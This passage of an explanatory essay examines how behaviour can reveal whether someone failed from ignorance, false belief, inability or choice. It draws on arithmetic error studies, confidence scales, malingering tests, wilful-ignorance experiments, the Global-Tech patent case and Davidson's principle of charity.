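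A more serious problem is that bugs often don't last. VanLehn gave 67 pupils two matching tests on consecutive days, with no teaching in between. Only three had the same bugs on both days, apart from slips. Nearly half used a correct procedure on both days and made only slips. If a bug were always a settled false belief, far more of the pupils who had one on the first day would have had the same one on the second.

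*Error Patterns* (Orey, 1987) compared the error patterns of five eight-year-olds with what they said and did in one-to-one interviews about subtraction, and found no clear connection. Five children are too few for a firm conclusion. Orey also argues that if a child learns something halfway through a test, their answers won't fit a single procedure, so a program designed to find one could misclassify learning as random error.

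### Gaps that pupils fill on the spot

*Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) explains why bugs come and go. A pupil who has forgotten a step of a procedure, or never learned it, eventually gets stuck. For instance, she may need to take one from a zero and know that she can't. A computer program would stop there, but she improvises. She may skip the step, or go back and try something else. Brown and VanLehn call this a *repair*, and the result can look just like a bug.

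The pupil in the second row of the table, who writes 198, may believe that nothing needs to be taken off when the next digit is a zero, or she may not know what to do about the zero and have decided to continue anyway. If she uses the same repair throughout, her errors will be as consistent as those of a pupil with a false belief.

Retesting a pupil on another day separates ignorance from false belief better than setting more sums on the same day. A pupil with a false belief should give the same answer again, while one who improvised may improvise differently. Among VanLehn's 67 pupils, 12 got stuck at the same points on both days but found different ways round them. The most natural reading is that they had a lasting gap in their knowledge and filled it with a temporary guess. The test is not conclusive, since a pupil might use the same repair from habit and, after enough repetition, may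 come to believe it is correct.

Knowing what a pupil has been taught also helps to tell ignorance from false belief. A few pupils always borrow from the leftmost column, so they work out 365 − 109 as 166 instead of 256. Every subtraction course that VanLehn knew of introduced borrowing with two-column problems, where the column to borrow from is also the leftmost one. A pupil who had seen only those examples could easily form the wrong rule from them. Her lessons make a false belief more likely before she writes anything, much as leaving the room did for the woman whose toy had moved.

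### Asking how sure someone is

A simpler method is to ask people how certain they are. Hasan, Bagayoko and Kelley (1999) proposed the *certainty of response index*, in which a student answers a multiple-choice question and then rates her certainty from 0 (a complete guess) to 5 (certain). A wrong answer counts as lack of knowledge if the rating is low and as a misconception if it is high. A right answer with a low rating was probably lucky.

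The method adds only a confidence rating to each question, but the cut-off between low and high confidence is arbitrary. Equally confident students may choose different ratings, and a single rating is quite noisy. *A factor mixture model for item responses* criticises earlier studies for both problems and replaces the fixed cut-off with a statistical model that estimates each student's ability and general level of confidence together. Its data came from 773 seventh graders who took an algebra test that included material they had not yet been taught.

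Confidence is also a less direct sign of belief than it seems. Koriat (2017) reviews experiments in which people chose between two answers and rated their confidence. People were more confident when they chose the answer that most others chose, even when it was wrong. This held for word matching, general knowledge and perceptual judgements. The result supports Hasan and colleagues in one respect, since people do make errors with conviction. But on a trick question, students who know the right answer may report less confidence than those who were misled, so a fixed confidence cut-off could misclassify some right answers as lucky guesses.

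People can also be confident about something they had never thought of before. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They give the same wrong answer and often feel sure of it, yet they had no belief about the price of this ball until someone asked. Their error may come from a quick way of handling the numbers. A high confidence rating for a wrong answer therefore shows that someone believes it now, but further questions are needed to show whether she already held a wider misconception. Language models raise a similar problem when they give confident wrong answers.

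Luck also distorts comparisons between students. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021) examine the concern that guessing on multiple-choice tests makes weaker students look worse at judging what they know. Imagined students who can always tell when they are guessing show the problem. Two of them each answer 100 four-option questions. One knows 20 answers and guesses the other 80, getting 20 of those right. Half of her 40 right answers will have low confidence ratings, as though she couldn't recognise what she knows. The other knows 80 answers and guesses five more correctly, so only about 6% of her right answers will have low confidence ratings.

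### Weak beliefs

Many beliefs lie between ignorance and conviction. If the woman at the boxes thinks the toy is slightly more likely to be in the first one, and gets one try each time, she should always go to the first box. Her choices will be just as consistent as those of someone who is certain. So if the pupil chooses the same wrong option five times, that is strong evidence that something draws her to it, but it doesn't show how confident she is.

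An observer can measure the strength of a belief by making certainty risky. In a marking scheme discussed for Moodle, a widely used teaching platform, students choose a level of certainty for each answer.

| Certainty | Mark if right | Mark if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 2 | −2 |
| High | 3 | −6 |

A student who thinks she has a 55% chance of being right can expect 0.55 marks on average if she chooses low, 0.2 if she chooses medium and −1.05 if she chooses high. Medium is the best choice between 67% and 80%, and high is the best above 80%. A student who wants the most marks should therefore report her certainty honestly, although one who enjoys a gamble may still overstate it.

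A certainty scale can also refer to what someone would do next. The one in *Defining and tracking medical student self-monitoring using multiple-choice question item certainty* runs from an answer that is "effectively a guess" to one based on sufficient information, and it includes the need to consult a colleague or a reference source. This ties the rating to looking things up, which people often do when they know they are ignorant.

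### Models with slips and guesses

Educational testing also has statistical models that allow for luck and carelessness. In the simplest ones, a student either has a skill or lacks it. The *slip* parameter is the probability that a student who has the skill answers wrongly, and the *guess* parameter is the probability that one who lacks it answers correctly. In the DINA model, which Brian Junker and Klaas Sijtsma described in 2001, a question may require several skills, and a student who lacks even one of them can only guess. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the 1990s for tutoring software, adds a probability of learning the skill between questions.

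These models estimate whether a skill is missing, but their basic form doesn't identify what has taken its place. They record only right and wrong, so five wrong answers on one tempting option count the same as five spread across different options. They also use a single guess parameter for everyone who lacks the skill. On a four-option question, a student with no idea has about a 25% chance of being right, while one who follows a misconception may have a 3% chance. If a class contains equal numbers of both, the parameter will come out at about 14%, which is too low for the first kind of student and too high for the second.

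Later models treat a misconception as something a student may have in addition to lacking a skill. Bor-Chen Kuo, Chun-Hua Chen and Jimmy de la Torre published one in 2018 that gives each question four probabilities of a right answer, depending on whether a student has the skills it requires and whether she has a misconception that interferes. If, among students who lack the skills, those without the misconception do better than those with it, the data show the difference between ignorance and false belief.

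A model with more parameters can also fit the same answers in more ways. In 2007 Joseph Beck and Kai-min Chang showed that very different settings of Bayesian knowledge tracing could predict the same scores but give different estimates of how many students had learned the skill. A class's rising scores might fit a model in which the students are learning, or one in which they already knew the skill and slipped a lot at first. Shayan Doroudi and Emma Brunskill argued in 2017 that the model usually has a single best solution, and that implausible estimates arise because real learning is more complicated than the model allows. On either view, a good fit to the scores does not show that the slips and guesses happened.

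### Animals that can decline a test

Although an animal can't rate its certainty, it can decline a test. In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton showed two rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, usually let them choose whether to take a memory test on it. On the other trials they had to take the test. Picking the right picture from a group earned them a favourite food, and picking a wrong one earned nothing. Declining the test always earned them a less attractive food.

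Both monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on those they could not avoid. When Hampton occasionally left out the first picture, so that there was nothing to remember, they declined the test more often, as one would expect if they declined when they had no memory to go on. A monkey with a false memory should instead take the test and confidently pick the wrong picture.

Critics dispute whether the monkeys knew that they had forgotten. In many earlier experiments the animal could see the difficult problem when it decided, so it could have learned to avoid certain displays. In 2008 David Smith and colleagues showed that a simple model could reproduce much of that behaviour if declining had a small, constant appeal and the animal declined whenever the other responses appealed less. Hampton's monkeys had to decide before they saw the test pictures, which removes that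 cue. But Hampton later warned that an animal might rely on other cues, such as having looked away from the screen when the picture appeared. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that such animals need no thoughts about their own minds. On his account, a weak memory gives the monkey a weak expectation of reward, so it prefers the certain food.

This dispute matters less for telling ignorance from false belief than for deciding whether monkeys reflect on their own minds. On either account, the monkey declines because it has no good memory of the picture. If Carruthers is right, declining shows that the monkey is ignorant but not that it knows it is ignorant.

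Looking for information is also ambiguous evidence of ignorance. In 2001, Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter hid a reward in one of several tubes and found that apes and young children were more likely to look inside before choosing if they hadn't seen where it went. This is consistent with their knowing that they didn't know, but an animal might also look around whenever nothing draws it to one tube. Call later found that apes checked more often when the food was better, even if they had watched him hide it. People do the same when they pat a pocket for a passport they remember packing. So an agent may search when it already has a belief but isn't sure enough of it for the stakes.

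### Ignorance that nobody has noticed

None of this works well for an agent that has not noticed its own ignorance. Suppose a tourist walks to a museum on a Monday, when it is closed. She may have believed it opened on Mondays, or never have thought about opening days. In both cases she goes straight to the door and is surprised that it won't open.

Asking her on the way there whether the museum is open might distinguish ignorance from false belief. If she already believed it was open, she will probably say so, and if she had never considered it, she may stop and check her phone. But the question can also create the belief it was meant to detect, because she may reason on the spot that most museums open every day and answer yes with some confidence. Asking why she thinks so would then be more informative than her first answer. If she remembers reading the wrong opening hours, she had a false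 belief before she set out.

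## How is inability or mistake told from choice?

People also fail by choice. A student who hands in a blank exam paper may have been unable to answer any of the questions, or she may have wanted to fail. A driver who leaves his car in a no-parking zone may have missed the sign, or he may have decided to risk the fine. People excuse inability and honest mistakes much more readily than choices. Even chimpanzees seem to react differently to a person who won't give them food than to one who can't.

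An observer can often tell choice from inability or mistake by changing something and watching whether the failure goes away. She can offer a larger reward for success, or supply information the agent may have lacked. Neither method works well on someone who has a strong reason to fake a failure, so psychologists use a different test in such cases.

### What would happen if she tried

The tests are based on the conditional analysis of ability, according to which an agent S has the ability to do an action A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

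David Hume suggested something similar in 1748. He wrote that we have liberty if we can stay still or move as we choose, and that everyone who isn't a prisoner in chains has this liberty.

An observer can use the analysis to put a number on how strongly a failure points to inability. Suppose that an agent without the ability always fails. Let t be the probability that an agent with the ability would try, and s the probability that she would try and still fail through bad luck or a slip, given that she tries. The likelihood ratio of a failure, for inability over ability, is then

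1 / (1 − t(1 − s))

If s is 5% and an able agent would certainly have tried, the ratio is 20. It falls to 1.9 if the chance that she would try was one in two, and to 1.1 if it was one in ten. An observer who can see that someone made no attempt learns nothing more from the failure itself.

Good golfers sometimes miss easy putts, which is why s is above zero. Such a miss is also a problem for the analysis. The golfer tried and failed, so it seems false that she would have succeeded if she had tried, yet she surely has the ability. One reply is that the analysis covers only specific ability, what she is in a position to do on this occasion, and that she keeps her general ability to sink such putts. The philosopher Romy Jaster instead takes ability to depend on the proportion of relevant situations in which an agent succeeds when she intends to. On that view, one miss is only weak evidence that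 the golfer lacks the ability, and an observer needs to know how she does over many attempts.

### When someone can't try

The standard objection to the conditional analysis is that something may prevent the agent from trying. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagines being offered a bowl of sweets that includes small red sugar balls, to which he has a pathological aversion, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he had chosen to take one, he would have taken it, so the conditional is true of him. But he can't choose to, so he is unable to touch one.

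Neither a guest with Lehrer's aversion nor a guest who simply prefers the green sweets tries to take a red one. An observer who concludes from this that both guests chose freely will be wrong about the one with the aversion.

Philosophers have answered Lehrer in several ways. Rogers Albritton's work suggests separating psychological from non-psychological ability and applying the conditional analysis only to non-psychological ability. The guest is then able to take the sweet in one sense and unable in another. But our ordinary idea of ability seems to include both. Donald Davidson replaced trying with having beliefs and desires that would make the action reasonable. That doesn't help either, because the guest's aversion prevents him from having the desire.

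Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues proposed in 2017 that someone can do A if some action is practically available to her and she would do A if she tried that action. This gives the right answer about the sweets if taking one isn't practically available to the guest, but it doesn't explain what makes an action available. Others treat ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile although it would not break if struck, and an ability might likewise survive an obstacle that would stop its owner from using it. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) argues that this approach shares some of the conditional analysis's problems. According to *Free will and the ability to do otherwise* (Kittle, 2015), the consensus is that the simple analysis fails.

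Albritton's distinction is probably the most useful one for an observer, even if it doesn't capture what people ordinarily mean by ability. It separates whether a person would succeed if they tried from what it would take to get them to try. Incentives are mainly relevant to the second question.

### Raising the stakes

Suppose someone offers Lehrer's guest $1,000 to eat a red sweet. If he eats it, he was probably not as helpless as he seemed. If he refuses, he may be unable to do it, or he may just want more money.

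In 2019, Uri Gneezy, John List and colleagues used an incentive in this way with high-school students in the United States and Shanghai, who took a 25-question mathematics test. Just before the test, some students received $25, or its equivalent, and learned that they would lose a dollar for every question they didn't answer correctly. The American students did substantially better with the money at stake, while the Shanghai students did about the same.

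This is good evidence because the students had no chance to learn any mathematics between hearing about the money and starting the test. Those who improved must already have known more than they would have shown with their usual effort. The researchers estimated that the same improvement on PISA, an international comparison of 15-year-olds, would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th place in mathematics in 2012. That is a rather bold extrapolation from two American schools, but the main finding doesn't depend on it.

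A reward that doesn't change performance is harder to interpret. The Shanghai students may already have been trying as hard as they could, in which case their scores were a fair measure of what they knew. But a reward can be too small to matter, or so large that it makes people perform worse. In experiments by Dan Ariely and colleagues (2009), people in rural India played games of skill and memory for different amounts of money, and those who could win the most generally did worst.

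Even a successful incentive can be hard to interpret. In 1994 Stephen Higgins and colleagues published a trial with 40 adults dependent on cocaine, all of whom received the same behavioural treatment. Half of them could also earn shopping vouchers by providing urine samples free of the drug. Over 24 weeks, the voucher group's longest stretch without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks, compared with 6.0 weeks for the others. That difference is hard to explain if addicts have no control over their drug use.

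But besides giving people a reason to abstain, the vouchers may have made abstaining easier, for example by providing a small success every few days. If so, the patients could abstain with the vouchers but perhaps not without them. Similarly, $1,000 might calm the phobic guest enough to do something he was previously unable to do. An incentive therefore shows that someone was able all along only if it gave them a reason to try and did not also make the task easier for them.

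### Scoring worse than a guesser

Incentives are least useful when a person already gains from failing. A man claiming a large sum for memory loss after an accident won't try harder on a memory test for $25. Faking or exaggerating symptoms for gain is called malingering, and psychologists look for it with *performance validity tests*, which measure whether someone is making an effort.

Many of these tests force the person to choose between two answers. The examiner shows him 50 pictures, then presents each one next to a new picture and asks which he has seen before. Someone with no memory of the pictures can only guess, and will get about 25 right. The probability that a guesser gets 15 or fewer right is

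P(15 or fewer) = ( C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,15) ) / 2^50 ≈ 0.003

where C(50,k) is the number of ways of choosing k pictures out of 50. Only about one guesser in 300 would do so badly. A man who scores 15 has almost certainly recognised many of the pictures and avoided them, which he couldn't have done if he had forgotten them all. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) calls scores below chance the best determinant of malingering. In a study of 374 patients, Loring, Larrabee and colleagues defined intentional distortion as a score significantly below chance on the difficult items of such a test.

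A score below chance rules out guessing, but it doesn't show that someone wanted to fail. Suppose a quiz asks for the capitals of Australia, Turkey and Brazil, and each question offers the real capital and the country's largest city as answers. Someone who believes that the capital is always the largest city will get nearly every question wrong while trying her best. Three-year-olds also score below chance on the false-belief task, and no one thinks they are failing on purpose.

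The design of memory tests largely avoids this problem. If the examiner decides at random which pictures to show first, no false belief about the world will happen to match the wrong answers. A person could still misunderstand the instructions and use a good memory to point to the new picture every time, scoring close to zero, but a few practice questions should reveal the misunderstanding.

The bigger weakness is that fakers rarely score below chance. Among 470 patients from clinics in the United States and Canada, nobody scored below chance on either of two forced-choice memory tests. Some scored around chance, and all of them had failed at least two other checks on their effort. The rate of below-chance scores also depends on the test. In *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009) compared results on three tests from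 1,032 people who reported brain injuries, toxic exposure or chronic pain, and found the fewest below-chance scores on the Test of Memory Malingering.

Such scores are uncommon because they require so many deliberate errors. A man who remembers every picture and deliberately gets half of them wrong scores 25, the score expected from guessing. To score 15, he has to get 35 wrong on purpose, and few people who want to look forgetful would think they needed to get that many wrong.

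A score above 15 is almost no evidence of honesty. Suppose that 5% of fakers score 15 or lower. Such a score is then about 15 times as likely from a faker as from an honest guesser. The other 95% of fakers score above 15, as do 99.7% of honest guessers. A score above 15 is therefore about 0.95 times as likely from a faker as from an honest guesser, and should hardly change an examiner's suspicions.

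Examiners usually deal with this by setting the pass mark far above chance. On the Test of Memory Malingering, which has 50 two-option questions, a common pass mark is 45, because even patients with considerable memory problems tend to reach it. This catches many more fakers, but no calculation shows that a man who scores 38 recognised the pictures he got wrong. The examiner has to compare him instead with patients whose problems are known to be real, and consider whether a condition such as dementia could have produced the same score.

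### Telling people what they didn't know

Giving someone the right information should change what she does if she failed out of ignorance or a false belief, but not if she knew the facts and chose accordingly.

Economists have a special interest in cases where a choice looks mistaken whatever the person wants. Take two health insurance plans that differ only in price and in the *deductible*, the amount the patient pays towards treatment each year before the insurer pays anything. One has a deductible of $1,000. The other has a deductible of $500 and costs $600 a year more. To keep the sum simple, suppose the insurer covers everything above the deductible. If treatment costs m dollars in a year, the plan with the low deductible costs its buyer an extra

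600 − ( min(m, 1000) − min(m, 500) )

The part in brackets is what she saves on treatment. It is at most $500, so she always loses at least $100, and she loses the full $600 if she stays healthy. Economists say the other plan *dominates* this one, meaning it is better in every case.

Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor (2017) studied a large American company where almost every health plan with a lower deductible was dominated, meaning that it cost more in total than another available plan however much care the employee used. Most of the 23,894 employees chose a dominated plan. Their extra spending came to 24% of the premiums for the plans they chose. Employees on low incomes were more likely to choose a dominated plan, although they could least afford it. Most people who had chosen one did not switch to a better plan the following year.

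An economist might ordinarily explain the choice of a low deductible by saying that the employee expects to be ill or dislikes risk. Neither explanation works here, because the plan leaves her worse off whether she is ill or not. (Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin make a similar argument about people who accept some bets.) She might still dislike large medical bills so much that she would rather pay more in regular instalments. Bhargava and colleagues tested this explanation in experiments with hypothetical choices. They concluded that people mostly didn't understand how the insurance worked, and that neither an informed dislike of high deductibles nor the length of the menu was the main reason for their choices.

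This happens at more than one employer. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) cites other studies of dominated health plans and examines how choosing one relates to another puzzling failure, not saving enough to get an employer's full matching pension contribution.

A field experiment by Jeffrey Kling and colleagues (2012) tested whether giving people information changes their choices. Older Americans who get prescription drug insurance through Medicare, a public programme, choose among many private plans. One group received a letter showing what each person's own drugs would cost under different plans. A comparison group received a letter directing them to the Medicare website, which had the same information for free. In the first group 28% changed plan, compared with 17% in the second, and the personalised letter reduced predicted costs by about $100 a year on average.

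So for roughly 11 in every 100 people, staying with the old plan had not been an informed preference. Another 17 would have switched anyway. The experiment doesn't show why the remaining 72 stayed. Some may already have had the best plan or liked theirs for reasons other than cost, but others may never have opened the letter.

James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian (2011) found a case in which information made very little difference. They studied employees aged over 59½ who could withdraw their pension savings at any time without a penalty. These employees could save enough to collect their employer's full contribution and then take all the money out, so saving less gave away part of their pay. Yet 36% of those eligible at seven companies saved less than that, and some lost as much as 6% of their annual pay. When the researchers told a group of these employees how much they were losing,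 contributions did not rise noticeably.

These people probably didn't want to give money away. They may have put off the paperwork, distrusted the offer, or known what was best and still not done it, through weakness of will. If information changes a person's choice, that is fairly good evidence that she had lacked the information, provided that the message didn't also persuade or pressure her. If her choice stays the same, she may have made it knowingly, but delay, distrust or weakness of will could also explain it.

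### Choosing not to know

The people in Kling's comparison group could have looked up the costs themselves. Most of those who didn't probably found it too much trouble. But people also avoid information because they suspect they won't like it, and then their ignorance is itself a choice.

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, devised the best-known experiment on this. Each chooser picked between two payments for herself and a stranger. In the basic version, she could see that option A gave her $6 and the stranger $1, while option B gave each of them $5. In this version, 74% of choosers gave up a dollar and took B.

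In another version the chooser saw only her own payments. A coin toss had already decided which of two games she was playing.

| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | chooser $6, stranger $1 | chooser $6, stranger $5 |
| Option B | chooser $5, stranger $5 | chooser $5, stranger $1 |

The chooser could find out whether interests conflicted by clicking a button, at no charge. About half of the choosers didn't click. When interests conflicted, everyone who hadn't clicked chose A, and 75% of those who had clicked chose B, the fair option. In total, 37% chose B in these cases, half the share who did so when everyone could see the amounts.

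The information test would be misleading here, because people who lacked the facts could have got them with one click. Many more people acted fairly when they were given the facts, so an observer using the test would conclude that the others had acted selfishly out of innocent ignorance. Simple selfishness doesn't explain their choices either, since most people in the basic version gave up a dollar for a stranger. Many of them seem to have been willing to be fair if they knew that fairness was called for, but happy not to find out.

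People might also avoid clicking because it takes a little effort and delays the payment, or because they tend to feel less guilty about harm they cause by doing nothing. Larson and Capra (2009) tried to remove these reasons. Their choosers had to open one of two folders, marked to reveal or not to reveal the stranger's payments, so both options took the same time and effort. The experimenters also could not tell who had chosen what. Even so, 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and all of them then took A. When interests conflicted, 78% chose the fair option with full information and 22% chose it without.

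The replication involved only 54 students, half of whom were choosers, so its percentages are imprecise. Among the choosers who looked and found that interests conflicted, 60% still took the extra dollar. Larson and Capra suggest that they felt less guilty because the stranger couldn't be sure they had looked. If that is right, people can use ignorance as an excuse even when they know the consequences of their choice.

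Later work confirms the effect but suggests it is smaller. In *Ignorance by choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. On average, 40% avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it. In the original experiment the difference was 37 points. In *Willful ignorance in social decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) find the behaviour across many methods and settings, though how common it is varies a good deal, even within a single study. Zachary Grossman had shown in 2014 that far fewer people stay ignorant when they have to act to avoid the information.

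The remaining dispute is about why people don't look. In *What's moral wiggle room?*, Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) point out that an observer could attribute a selfish choice not to look to lack of time, a wish not to be nosy, or feeling overwhelmed by the decision. These other possible explanations make not looking a good excuse, and they also make the excuse hard to tell from a genuine reason. They add that the 2007 paper's explanation is hard to refute because it allows for other, unnamed mechanisms.

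Christine Exley and Judd Kessler tested whether people avoid information to protect their image, using 6,421 participants. They kept the set-up almost unchanged but added conditions in which avoiding the information could not make anyone look or feel less selfish. People avoided it less in those conditions, but many still did. The desire to protect one's image therefore explains some of the avoidance, but apparently much less than researchers had assumed. The rest may come from confusion, inattention or not caring enough to click, so the 40% who avoid information in a typical experiment can't all be looking for an excuse.

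This comparison matters more than the number of people who fail to look. In *Willful inattention*, Orquin, Pittarello and colleagues use the same reasoning when they define wilful inattention as paying less attention than usual out of a wish to avoid something. A shopper who barely glances at a label about animal welfare may just be in a hurry, but if she reads equally long labels about other things, she is more likely to be avoiding the information. Vu suggests that people might avoid information less if the decision were not presented in strongly moral terms, because it would then threaten their self-image less. Such a change should have little effect on distracted people, so it could be a way to tell avoidance from distraction, but researchers have yet to test the idea systematically.

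### Wilful blindness in law

Courts must decide when to treat someone who avoided learning a fact as though she knew it. The leading American case is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, decided by the Supreme Court in 2011. SEB, a French company, held an American patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one of these fryers in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. The fryer carried no American patent markings because SEB had made it for sale abroad. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him it was a copy. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha supplied its fryers to companies that sold them in the United States.

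SEB accused Pentalpha of inducing others to infringe its patent. The Court held that this requires knowledge that the acts in question infringe a patent, but that wilful blindness can take the place of knowledge. It set two conditions:

- the defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists,
- the defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

These conditions exclude the tourist who never thought about whether the museum was open. They also exclude recklessness, in which someone knows of a substantial risk and carries on, and negligence, in which someone should have known of the risk but didn't. A lower court had accepted deliberate indifference to a known risk, but the Supreme Court said this was not enough.

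Most of the evidence against Pentalpha concerned what it did before anyone accused it. Its chief executive held many American patents and knew that products for foreign markets usually lack American patent markings. He could not give a good reason for not telling the lawyer where the fryer's design came from, and the Court could think of none except that it would let the company deny knowledge later. An honest company that wanted to know whether it could sell the fryer would have told the lawyer, since that was the most useful thing he could have learned.

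Justice Anthony Kennedy, the only dissenter, replied that wilful blindness is not knowledge. Someone may think it highly probable that a product infringes a patent and still conclude, on reflection, that it doesn't. Kennedy is right about the states of mind. The majority's view is easier to defend as a claim about blame, namely that a person who arranges her own ignorance shouldn't benefit from it.

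Most of the people who did not press the button in the 2007 experiment would probably not meet the Court's conditions. They knew the chance of harming the stranger was only one in two, which is hard to call a high probability, and they avoided learning the truth by doing nothing. Larson and Capra's participants at least had to reach for a folder labelled as not revealing the payments.

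## Can behaviour alone settle what an agent believes and wants?

Offering a student money for correct answers shows what she can do only if she wants the money. Similarly, sending someone the prices of rival insurance plans shows what he hadn't known only if he wants to pay less. In each test, the observer assumes one state of mind in order to learn about another. Watching for longer doesn't remove the need for such assumptions, because even a complete record of what an agent would do in every situation fits many combinations of beliefs and desires, some of them exact opposites. To choose between them, the observer has to assume something about how beliefs and desires lead to action, though a fairly modest assumption is often enough.

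### Any action fits any belief

Philosophical behaviourists tried to define beliefs by behaviour. On a simple version of their view, to expect rain is to be disposed to carry an umbrella, shut the windows and so on. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both objected in 1957 that a belief does not lead to any particular behaviour by itself, because what people do about rain also depends on what they want. Geach's example was the writer Samuel Johnson, who did penance by standing bareheaded in the market place at Uttoxeter. If Johnson was waiting for a shower to soak him, he was acting on his belief that it would rain, but nobody could have recognised this without knowing that he wanted to do penance.

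Adding a desire to the behavioural definition of a belief doesn't help, because a desire doesn't lead to any particular behaviour on its own either. A thirsty person's actions depend on where she thinks the water is. Functionalists later avoided this circle by defining belief and desire together, through their joint role in producing action. But an observer still can't tell from that definition which belief and which desire produced a particular act.

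Any action fits any belief, given a suitable desire. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, gives a deliberately absurd example. An animal screams because it wants to eat an eagle and thinks the scream will make the eagle fall dead. Nobody would accept this explanation, but it fits the scream, so the reason for rejecting it has to come from something other than the scream itself.

Behaviourists hoped that speech would help, since people can say what they believe. In *Perceiving*, Chisholm considers Rudolf Carnap's proposal that a speaker's word applies to anything that meets the speaker's condition for being willing to use it. Suppose Karl, who speaks German, takes a fox for a dog and says "Hund". The fox meets his condition for using the word, so on Carnap's definition it is a *Hund* and Karl has made no mistake. Counting only what Karl usually calls things doesn't fix this,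 because if this is the only fox he has ever met, the definition still implies that it isn't a *Fuchs* (German for "fox"). We could get the right answer by saying that "Hund" applies to whatever Karl must *believe* something to be before he will use the word, but this relies on the notion of belief, which the behaviourist was trying to define.

### Alice's call

In Bennett's example one explanation is silly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a poker hand for which two opposite explanations both make sense. Alice has a full house, three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call (match his bet and compare hands) or fold (give up the pot).

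She may want to win money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win as much as possible.

| | Alice thinks she has the better hand | Alice thinks Bob has the better hand |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to win money | Call | Fold |
| She wants to lose to Bob | Fold | Call |

Suppose Alice calls a bet in poker. Either she thinks she is ahead and wants money, or she thinks she is behind and wants to lose. Both explanations make the call certain, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and the call is no evidence for one over the other.

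The call does rule out the other two combinations, which can be informative. Suppose an observer starts out 95% sure that Alice wants money and, independently, 90% sure that she thinks she is ahead. The two remaining combinations had probabilities of 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 and 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the observer should now be about 99.4% sure that Alice wants money. This observer learns about Alice's desires by combining the call with an existing view of her beliefs. An observer who started at 50% on both questions has no such view and would still be at 50%.

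In practice, people would watch Alice play other hands, including some where she knew what Bob held. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would usually reveal what she wants, but only to observers who already make many assumptions about people. One is that she wants the same thing all evening. But she might play to win in the early hands so that Bob enjoys beating a strong opponent later.

Looking inside Alice's head could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine two procedures she might follow. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. Someone who found the first procedure in her head would conclude that she wanted money. But they would still have to know that the quantity they had found stood for her chance of winning, and quantities in a brain aren't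 labelled.

Alice might also have two reasons for calling, say winning the money and looking brave, and act on only one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Davidson held that the reason she acts on is the one that causes her action. If so, there is a fact about why she called, but her call would look the same whichever reason caused it.

### Davidson's charity

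Donald Davidson studied a version of this problem in which the observer has to work out both what a speaker believes and what his words mean. He imagined an interpreter who starts out knowing nothing about the speaker's language, beliefs or culture. The speaker says "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. He may mean "rabbit", or he may mean "cat" and keep mistaking rabbits for cats. As with Alice, the interpreter can change one part of the explanation, the meaning or the belief, and still fit the behaviour by changing the other.

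Davidson's answer was the *principle of charity*, which Ludwig divides into two principles in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*. Under the principle of coherence, the interpreter treats the speaker as largely consistent, and as acting reasonably given his beliefs and desires. Under the principle of correspondence, she assumes that his beliefs about his surroundings are mostly true. She can then start to interpret his words. If he says "Gavagai" when a rabbit is in front of him, she can assume he believes a rabbit is there, so the word probably has to do with rabbits.

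Davidson also argued that error makes sense only against a background of much true belief. Suppose someone wrongly thinks that there is a gun in the desk drawer. For this to be a belief about a gun, Ludwig explains, she must also believe that guns fire bullets, that drawers open, that a desk is larger than its drawer and so on. If she lacks too many of these beliefs, it becomes unclear whether she has any belief about a gun, even a false one. Likewise, the woman at the boxes can have a false belief about where the toy is only because she understands what toys and boxes are.

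Mistakes also make it worth attributing beliefs at all. Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, quotes Davidson's summary that "Error is what gives belief its point." As long as the interpreter and the speaker agree, she can predict what he will do by looking at the world. She needs to say what *he* believes only when he gets something wrong.

For Davidson, an interpreter must find enough consistency in someone's behaviour for there to be anything to interpret. This is a condition of interpretation, not a discovery that people are rational. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* stresses that coherence is neither a hypothesis about how clever the person is nor a kindness to him. So no behaviour could ever reveal an agent with largely incoherent beliefs, because the interpreter would stop attributing beliefs before reaching that conclusion.

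The case for correspondence is weaker. Davidson argued that interpreters need it, and that interpretation must be possible because language is by nature a means of communication. Ludwig compares this to arguing that nature is uniform because induction, or inferring the future from the past, depends on it. That argument works only for someone who already knows that induction is reliable. Ludwig also points out that people could use a language to communicate with others who have similar beliefs, even if a stranger could never work out what they meant. Ellis argues more generally that Davidson assumes minds must be open to interpretation and never supports this assumption.

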